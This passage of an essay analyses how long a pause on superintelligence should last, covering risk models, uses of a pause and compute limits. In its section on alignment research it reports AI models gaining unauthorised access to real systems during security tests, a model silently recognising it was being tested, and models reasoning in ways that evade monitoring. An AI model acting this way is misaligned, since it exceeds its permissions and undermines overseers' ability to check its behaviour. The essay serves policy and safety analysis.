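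### Replies to Bostrom's 2026 paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom acknowledges this and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström calls that a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. This seems too harsh, since the title of Bostrom's paper states the restriction to existing people. But the comparison with surgery is easy to repeat without the restriction, and it is then misleading, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future generations from existing, as human extinction would.

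Bostrom defended his approach in the discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixture of views and was worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critics replied that caring less about future people differs from being indifferent to extinction, and that hardly any voter or government is indifferent to it.

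One commenter calculated how long people would delay launch if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, purely self-interested people would launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%, and could expect an average of 774 more years of life. If they accepted a tenth less, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%. Bostrom's delays therefore depend heavily on the assumption that people care nothing for later generations, though this degree of altruism still wouldn't justify a delay of two centuries.

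The same commenter pointed out that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. That plan would at least leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about the future should think a 97% risk of extinction even worse. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that point. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. His answer deals with the 97% figure, but the more elaborate versions of the model can also favour launching at risks of 20% or 30%, and the commenter's comparison applies to those risks too.

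Häggström doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects that if people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A pause also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, including patients whom an early launch might save. But a population can end a pause it regrets, whereas extinction is permanent, so it is reasonable to ask for broader consent to a launch than to a pause.

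Several critics said that Bostrom considers too few ways of living longer. He accepts that it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that better medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. But he never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. This omission matters for a long pause because existing AI could stay in use and might speed up medical research.

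### Why the two answers differ

The same formula can produce both very long and very short delays. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that builds up while humanity waits. This section uses a simplified model of the same type, and the results are new calculations, not figures from Bostrom or Binder.

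The model has three quantities:

- *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that a launch today would end in catastrophe.
- *k* is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that probability, so that after *t* years it is *P*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kt*</sup>.
- *m* is the *background risk*, the yearly risk that remains while AI is paused. For civilisation it is the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and for an individual it is the risk of dying.

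To reach a good future, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. The chance of both is

e<sup>−*mt*</sup> × (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kt*</sup>).

If the launch risk has fallen to *P*, a little more waiting reduces it at the rate *kP*. The same wait uses up some of the chance of success, at the rate *m*(1 − *P*). The best moment to launch is when these are equal, which happens when

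*P* = *m* / (*m* + *k*).

If the launch risk is already below this level, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*P*<sub>0</sub>(*m* + *k*)/*m*].

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, halving about every 35 years, while civilisation's background risk is 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is then after about 118 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 4.8%. For an average person with a 2.5% yearly risk of dying, launching is best at any launch risk below 56%. The starting risk is already below that, so that person should want to launch today.

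With the same 50% launch risk, other rates of progress give:

| Yearly fall in launch risk (*k*) | Best wait for civilisation (*m* = 0.1%) | Best wait for an average living person (*m* = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 220 years | None |
| 2% | 118 years | None |
| 10% | 39 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 5 years |

The two columns assume the same technology and research but different background risk. Their results are similar when safety improves quickly, but when it improves slowly, the interests of living people and their descendants conflict severely. In the 118-year example, waiting raises civilisation's chance of a good outcome from 50% to 85%, but cuts the average living person's chance of seeing it from 50% to about 5%. Even 5% is an overestimate, because the model ignores ageing and almost nobody alive today would live another 118 years.

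The best wait also has an upper limit, whatever the rate of progress. With a launch risk of 50%, the limit is about 0.23/*m* years. For an average living person that is about nine years, which explains why so many of Bostrom's delays are under ten years. The limit is about two years for someone with ten years left to live and about fourteen for someone with sixty. Bostrom likewise notes that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

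For civilisation, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is at most about 230 years, however fast research progresses. It is longer than a century only if research reduces launch risk by between about 0.13% and 2.6% a year. Miller's "few centuries" would therefore be too long unless the launch risk were well above 50% or the background risk well below 0.1%. Waiting more than about 690 years would be worse than launching today at 50% risk, even if the eventual launch were perfectly safe, because there would be a more than 50% chance that another catastrophe had struck first.

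For a million years to be the best wait, the background risk would have to be below about one in four million a year.

This model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, although the easiest problems probably get solved first. It also assumes that everyone knows the launch risk and that all safe futures are equally good, so it ignores any harm from value drift. It leaves out the benefits that stronger AI would bring before superintelligence, and the harm that a pause might do through enforcement, a sudden jump in capability at the end, or never ending. Finally, it assumes that the world can choose its launch date, but an agreement with a 2% yearly chance of collapse would have only about a 9% chance of lasting 118 years. Safety research done before an early collapse would still be useful, but a race might follow, and the launch could be more dangerous than the model implies.

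Governments complicate this further, because they may care more about their own survival than about civilisation's. In the 2% example, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war might accept a launch risk of 33%, whereas civilisation as a whole should wait until the risk is under 5%. Making AI somewhat safer could then raise the danger, if it led a threatened government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

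### How dangerous the wait would be

The 0.1% figure for civilisation's background risk is close to what Toby Ord's estimates imply. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. He gave one in thirty each to engineered pandemics and to unforeseen threats of human origin, one in fifty to other human causes, and about one in a thousand each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These non-AI risks add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year.

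These are one person's careful judgements, and Ord says any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. In the 2% example, a background risk of 0.03% a year would give a best wait of about 176 years, and 0.3% would give about 67. An error of that size changes the best wait by decades, but does not reduce it from a century to a few months or extend it to a million years.

The risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, is much smaller. Ord put it at about one in ten thousand a century, or one in a million a year. That is still about four times too high for a million-year wait to be the best choice when launch risk starts at 50%. If humanity had abolished war and engineered pandemics but could do nothing about natural dangers, its chance of surviving a million years would be about 37%, so waiting that long would be worse than launching immediately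 with a 50% chance of catastrophe. People would presumably learn to deflect asteroids and survive eruptions in that time, so the comparison is too pessimistic, but a million-year pause would depend on their doing so.

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. Otherwise delay tends to raise the total, because a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from the other dangers. In the 2% example, with background risk at 0.1%, delay helps only if the launch risk is above 4.8%. At a launch risk of 10%, the best delay would be 37 years. So people who agree on how much future generations matter may still disagree about a long pause solely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

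The background risk would change during a pause. McAleese expects much of the non-AI danger to come from advanced technologies such as synthetic biology, which could keep developing while AI did not. AI already in use would add to the danger too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates the hazard of running existing systems, which accumulates for as long as they are in use, from the hazard of moving to a stronger system. A pause on frontier AI stops only the second. Ord's estimates for non-AI dangers do not include the hazard from existing systems, so the background risk during a real pause could be higher than 0.09% a year.

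Governments could also try to lower the background risk. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% a year would lengthen the best wait in the 2% example from 118 years to about 230 and raise the chance of eventual success from 85% to about 97%. Better defences against pandemics and a lower chance of nuclear war are valuable anyway, but a country committed to a long pause would have an extra reason to pursue them.

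### Economic growth against extinction

The people alive today in Bostrom's analysis mainly want longer lives, but AI could also make them much richer. The economist Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) how much existential risk that wealth would be worth. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it before shutting it off and keeping the gains.

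How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much people would pay to stay alive. Jones starts by assuming that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% annual risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption a year. AI adds 10% a year, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, further gains in consumption matter less to them and survival matters more. Under *logarithmic utility*, where every doubling of consumption is equally good, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption after 40 years of this growth. The risk is then as bad as losing 10% of consumption a year, which cancels the gain from AI, and society should stop running it.

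By that time consumption would have grown more than 50-fold, and the total chance of extinction would have been about one in three. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Jones found it surprising that people with these preferences would accept such a gamble. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would cost 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never run the AI.

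The result also changes a great deal if the benefit of extra wealth shrinks faster as people get richer. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and the other figures unchanged, society would stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. So greater wealth is a weak reason for people who are already comfortable to gamble, and longer life is a stronger one. When Jones assumes that AI also reduces mortality, people accept much more risk, because they are trading one threat to their lives against another.

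Jones's example can't be used to work out how long to wait, because the risk in it never falls, and shutting AI off for ten years would only postpone that risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. A correction to that work in August 2025 reported a coding error in the original results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pause was best in cases where the original results had favored no pause.

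### How fast the risk would fall

All the delays above depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of a launch, and nobody has measured that rate. Gan argues that it is the central unknown in any plan to slow AI down, because regulators have to write the rules before they learn whether extra time makes a launch much safer.

Gan studies a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. The limit on delay represents the threat that a rival would catch up during a longer one. In the worked scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, the strongest system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without further safety work. Researchers would have to halve that risk almost six times to meet the ceiling. If a developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each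 halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months.

A developer could do this and still finish only modestly late by working on safety alone at first, then returning to its original development schedule. Its stock of chips would have grown in the meantime, so it could follow that schedule with a smaller share of them and leave more for safety. If research were just productive enough for the regulator to keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

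The 118-year wait assumes that launch risk halves every 35 years. If it halved every 2.9 months, as danger does in Gan's scenario, the best wait for civilisation would be about two and a half years, even counting everyone who might ever live. The comparison is rough, because Gan models danger that accumulates during development rather than a single launch. But it means that concern for future generations justifies a century-long pause only if safety research is also slow, though not so slow that waiting is pointless.

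## What the time would be used for

How quickly a pause makes AI safer depends on what people do during it. Supporters of a long pause mostly want the time for alignment research, for raising human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence, or for the long reflection, in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything it cannot undo. These projects would take very different amounts of time.

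### Alignment research on existing systems

During a pause on frontier AI, researchers could spend years studying the faults of existing models instead of starting again with each new one. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in its reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

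Researchers also have better tools than they did a few years ago. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information, although nothing in the training directly rewards truthful descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

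These tools are still far from giving a full understanding of how a model works. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, used to aim mainly for that understanding. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account has proved difficult, and tools for translating internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Many of Lindsey's reasons concern urgent problems with current models, so a team that expected a thirty-year pause might well return to seeking a full understanding.

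A pause would also stop models from becoming harder to monitor. Developers can catch some problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

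Developers' own risk assessments give a rough idea of how far alignment has come. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible" in the summer of 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put a similar risk at "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on that report, but it suggests that current models are safe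 largely because they are weak, so their safety is no reassurance about stronger models.

### What may need stronger systems

Some alignment problems may not appear until models are more capable. Anthropic says its assessment is limited because relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety before the decisive system exists, because until then researchers can develop theory and study the system's precursors but do not know its design. He therefore wants a pause to come late.

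Stronger AI could also do some of the research, though Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on this. The first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would be more dangerous, and researchers would have to either align them or get useful work out of them while they were misaligned.

Safety researchers disagree about whether a three-year pause would be worth three times as much as a one-year pause. Some think the quality of management matters more than the length, so one well-run year could be better than three badly run ones. They imagine a late pause in which AI does most of the safety research, and the speed of that research depends on which systems people can trust and how well they understand the results. They think good management could make the research more than ten times as fast, whereas persuading governments to accept a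 pause ten times as long would take immense political effort.

The opposing view is that if the pause has a fixed length and starts when AI can already help with alignment, everyone will probably die soon after it ends, whoever is in charge. On this view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause simply because people get to live for three years instead of one.

The two sides disagree about whether an AI system good enough to speed up alignment research would already be dangerous. Those who stress management think that models are improving faster at research than at sabotage. They illustrate the choice with made-up figures, in which stronger systems do faster research at a higher risk of extinction. The last two columns below work out what forty years' worth of research would then take:

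| AI system | Speed of research | Extinction risk per year | Time for 40 years' worth of research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Stronger | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

If these figures are right, a longer pause would let researchers use a safer system, so its length matters even to someone who mainly cares about good management.

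Barnett expects the benefits of a pause to diminish as it gets longer, while its drawbacks may grow. Diminishing returns are likely if nobody knows even roughly how hard alignment is. Suppose solving alignment will take between 1 and 100 years, and each doubling of the time within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. A ten-year pause would then have a 50% chance of being long enough, and a thirty-year pause a 74% chance. The next seventy years would add only 26 percentage points.

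Research could also stall completely. If the remaining problems exist only in stronger systems, another fifty years of work on today's models might add little. One participant in the debate over pause length would rather have a single year with AI close to superintelligence than a century with AI frozen at its current level. That preference is reasonable for someone who expects to control such a system. Scher and colleagues don't expect that, so they want to stop well before that point.

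### Raising human intelligence first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people can solve alignment, but that today's researchers are not able enough. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from one that only seemed right. Chemistry could develop despite such mistakes, but the first misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to produce people one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, who might notice their own errors and know when they really had a solution.

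They see this as the most promising of several options but are very uncertain that it would work. Another page of the supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might also design better treaties and institutions. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, argues that having smarter people would weaken the motive for building advanced AI, because millions of geniuses could work on cancer and ageing without it.

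Most of the methods under discussion involve embryos. Clinics could select embryos whose genes predict higher intelligence, or edit the genes directly. In *iterated embryo selection*, scientists would make eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, so that several generations of selection happen before anyone is born. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* discusses claims that this could in theory produce IQs above 300. Scores that high have no clear meaning, since nobody has ever had one.

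Better embryos would not shorten the time children take to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years, and concludes that AI might arrive first. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot win a race against AI, which is one reason they want to stop the race. They expect even a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve alignment.

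If developing the methods and changing the law took 10 years, the children took 25 years to become researchers, and the research took another 20, the pause would have to last 55 years. Yudkowsky and Soares also want intelligence to rise slowly, so that enhanced people keep recognisably human motives. If that took three generations of 25 years each, the total would be about 105 years. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the supplement lists this only as a possibility.

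Laws and moral opposition could stop the plan before any children are born under it. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country prohibits or heavily restricts editing the genes of human embryos. Ord told Wiblin that intellectuals in the decades around 1900 widely expected people to breed or engineer superior humans once they knew how, but moral attitudes changed and people stopped wanting to. Ord takes this as evidence that people could also come to reject reckless AI research. The same change is an obstacle for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their plan requires the world to keep a strong taboo on AI development while giving up its strong taboo on genetically engineering humans.

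Enhanced people might also use their abilities badly. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues that keeping a greatly enhanced successor species on humanity's side could be harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They take the danger of a power grab seriously, and would choose visibly altruistic people and put them in well-designed institutions. Their reply works only if enhancement stays modest, and after several generations of success there would be pressure to go further. The children would also be free to choose their own careers, and many might have no interest in alignment.

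### The long reflection

Greater intelligence might not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI. They lack a workable moral theory, overestimate their understanding of philosophy and strategy, compete for status and are easy to manipulate. Dai thinks these flaws would be hard to fix even with enhancement or help from AI, but hopes people will slowly outgrow them, as they seem to have partly done already, if nobody gains the power to disrupt the process.

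The long reflection has a similar purpose. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that it might last tens of thousands of years and that decisions such as whether to spread to the stars should wait.

*For A Deep Reflection* gives an example of what could go wrong without such reflection. Under one moral theory, a population's value is its total welfare, so a future with vast numbers of barely happy minds could be very good. Under another, each person's welfare counts only above some threshold and any shortfall is subtracted, so the same future would be bad. A civilisation that filled the galaxies according to the wrong theory might do enormous harm while believing it was doing good.

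*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects the proposed lengths, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. In a reply to Dai, Ord said that thousands of years would be ideal and that millions were an upper bound, after which humanity would start to lose appreciable fractions of its future. MacAskill has called 10,000 years almost nothing compared with the billions of years humanity might last. These long figures mostly describe how long humanity could wait without losing much of its future, and nobody has shown that moral philosophy needs that much time.

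Ord also said that he had always meant the reflection to come before superintelligence. He thinks MacAskill did too, although MacAskill gave AI a large role in it in a 2018 interview. If a safe superintelligence came first, the reflection might be short. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could help people make more progress in a few years than they would make alone in a thousand. But they would have to trust the AI's moral arguments, and Dai worries that people are easily fooled by arguments that only sound plausible.

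### Whether anyone could keep the reflection open

In excerpts quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that a long reflection would need a world government. He reasons that many small local choices push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. He also thinks people would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

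Ord calls part of this a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people had judged each one worthwhile. This is much easier to enforce than the ban Hanson describes. But it would also allow most of the gradual changes that worry Hanson, so the society that finished the reflection could be very different from the one that started it.

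Someone would still have to decide which steps were too radical. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, notes the objection that setting up the reflection requires some of the decisions it is supposed to make. A commenter on Hanson's article gives the example of ageing. A government might fund research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid any treatment that lets people live beyond 120, because a society of ageless people could be hard to undo. The commenter finds it unrealistic that such a ban could last for millennia, which seems right. A pause limited to frontier AI would avoid this dispute but leave other irreversible decisions open.

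### Competition and variety

A world as static as the one Hanson fears would also have less competition. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that this could make people worse at finding the truth. Firms lose money when they misunderstand their customers, and states that misunderstand the world lose wars. Without these penalties, ideas could spread because they are enjoyable or help their followers win status. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at others' expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

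MacAskill wants the reflection to increase cultural and intellectual variety, with fairly free migration so that people can show which societies they prefer. He also suggests that international rules might stop any one country from becoming so populous that it could dominate the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that these aims conflict. If the most attractive country had reached its population limit, it would have to turn migrants away, and their choices would no longer reveal much about which societies they prefer.

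Much of this objection depends on growth being limited, and the essay acknowledges that MacAskill does not clearly call for that. A moratorium on superintelligence alone would leave firms, universities and countries free to compete in most other ways. The objection would be much stronger if enforcing the moratorium required a single authority with power over all of them.

### Value drift over centuries

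*Value drift* is a gradual change in what people care about that they would not have endorsed at the outset. Small changes can add up. If each generation passed on 98% of its values and generations were 25 years apart, about 78% would remain after three centuries, 45% after a thousand years and almost nothing after ten thousand. Values do not actually disappear at a steady rate, and some may last much longer than others, but a million-year reflection would span 40,000 generations.

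Supporters of the reflection want values to change, so they need some way of telling improvement from drift. Keeping the values of 2026 would prevent both. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* who raises the idea admits that past civilisations would have used the same rule to preserve the obedience of wives to husbands. Letting each generation judge for itself would not reliably catch drift, because people whose values have drifted will usually approve of the result.

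Ord is optimistic because moral thinking has improved greatly over three thousand years without any formal plan. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Another commenter thinks much of the improvement came from technology, with machines making slavery less useful and cameras making cruelty harder to hide. If that is right, time alone may do little to improve moral thinking, and people could become less moral again if circumstances changed.

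The pause itself could also shape values. Barnett notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and fears that a strict worldwide regime would have a similarly lasting effect. Existing AI could shape values too, if billions of people spent centuries taking advice from a few models that gave similar answers. Dai doubts Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and reflect afterwards, because a flawed humanity could go wrong early in the reflection and never recover.

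Values would also change without a pause, and powerful AI might change them faster, so drift is a weaker argument against a pause than it first appears. But drift does limit what waiting can achieve. Justifying ten thousand years of reflection would require some reason to expect improvement in every century, and three thousand years of uneven progress is weak evidence for that.

### Why only some uses need centuries

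Alignment research has no fixed minimum duration. Governments can fund more researchers, run more experiments at once and use existing AI to assist the work, so a few decades of serious effort could accomplish far more than the same period at today's scale. Scher and colleagues expect governments to want at least several years however quickly the research goes, to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.

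Money cannot speed up the other two uses in the same way. Children take about 25 years to become researchers, and a cautious programme would need several generations. The long reflection would also take generations, because it relies on people raised in different circumstances questioning what their parents took for granted.

Alignment could still take a century if progress were very slow, as in the earlier calculation of how the best delay depends on the speed of safety research. But if thirty years of well-funded work had achieved little, the remaining problems would probably either appear only in stronger systems, in which case more waiting would not help, or be too hard for unaided people, which is the argument for human enhancement. Someone who wants a pause only for alignment research therefore has good reason to plan for decades but little reason to commit to centuries in advance.

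## What a pause would have to hold back

A pause lasts only as long as no one can build the forbidden systems. Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and by finding better methods, and more of one can make up for less of the other. An agreement that limited only one of them would therefore eventually fail. Even if it limited both, some progress would continue each year despite the rules, and for a pause to last a century, that yearly progress would have to be very small because it would accumulate.

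### How compute and algorithms combine

Gains from better hardware and better methods multiply. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, at recognising images had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chip progress, implies that hardware became about 11 times as efficient over the same period. Together the two gains come to a factor of about 480.

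For language models, the recent pace is faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe to measure how much capability extra compute adds. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. Among the leading models, better methods added about 0.297 units a year at a fixed amount of compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

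That figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a 50-fold one, depending on which of Meta's model families they used. Frontier models were improving by about 0.55 units a year in total. By the central estimate, a little over half of that progress would have continued with training compute frozen, so a cap on compute is not enough.

A ban that covered only research would also fail. Developers of notable models have increased their compute about fourfold a year, and they could keep doing so without new methods until they ran short of money, chips or electricity.

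The stage of training that the rules cover also matters. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as coding. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also warned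 that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training, chips and research. The H100 in the table is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
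| Further training of an existing model | Over 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and those limits | Medium | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors both approve, using only methods on an approved list |
| Training | Under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that advances frontier AI or would make cheating harder to detect | Any | Forbidden |

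Existing models have a lower limit because developers have already published the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but governments might be able to stop people from substantially improving them.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the main limit slightly below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for error, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by the middle of that year. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

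The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. With optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Two years is a serious obstacle for a company in a race, but it is short compared with a century-long pause. A group with 16 chips could train for ten years and reach 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took, if nobody noticed and the chips kept working.

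### Why the draft bans research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. The first is that methods keep improving. Using an older estimate than Ho and colleagues', they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after three years a single H100 could do what had taken 16, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to make monitoring data centres useless. It is unclear whether anyone could monitor everybody's computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.

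Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold improvement each year would give governments time to tighten the limits, but a jump might give them no warning.

The third reason, which is also the draft's most serious weakness, is that approaches to AI other than deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, might succeed and would probably need far less compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to this. They define AI broadly so that researchers can't escape the rules by switching approach, but that doesn't help inspectors find a project that needs no data centre. They think the agreement would probably work if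 governments adopted it soon. Over a century, it is much harder to dismiss the chance that someone finds an approach that needs far less compute. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, as Barnett points out in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, so human-level intelligence is physically possible without a data centre.

A research ban also needs a definition of the research it forbids. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt one for rules that would limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. They say the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect test, so they prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing companies down over a few years, but in a century-long pause such work could be the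 main danger, because small improvements would accumulate and large experiments would be the easiest to stop.

Existing AI makes the ban harder still. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of this work, because otherwise governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. A pause that left today's systems in use would leave researchers with a large supply of AI assistants, so a research ban would have to cover what people ask those systems to do.

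Research inside the companies is also speeding up. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

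### The limits a year later

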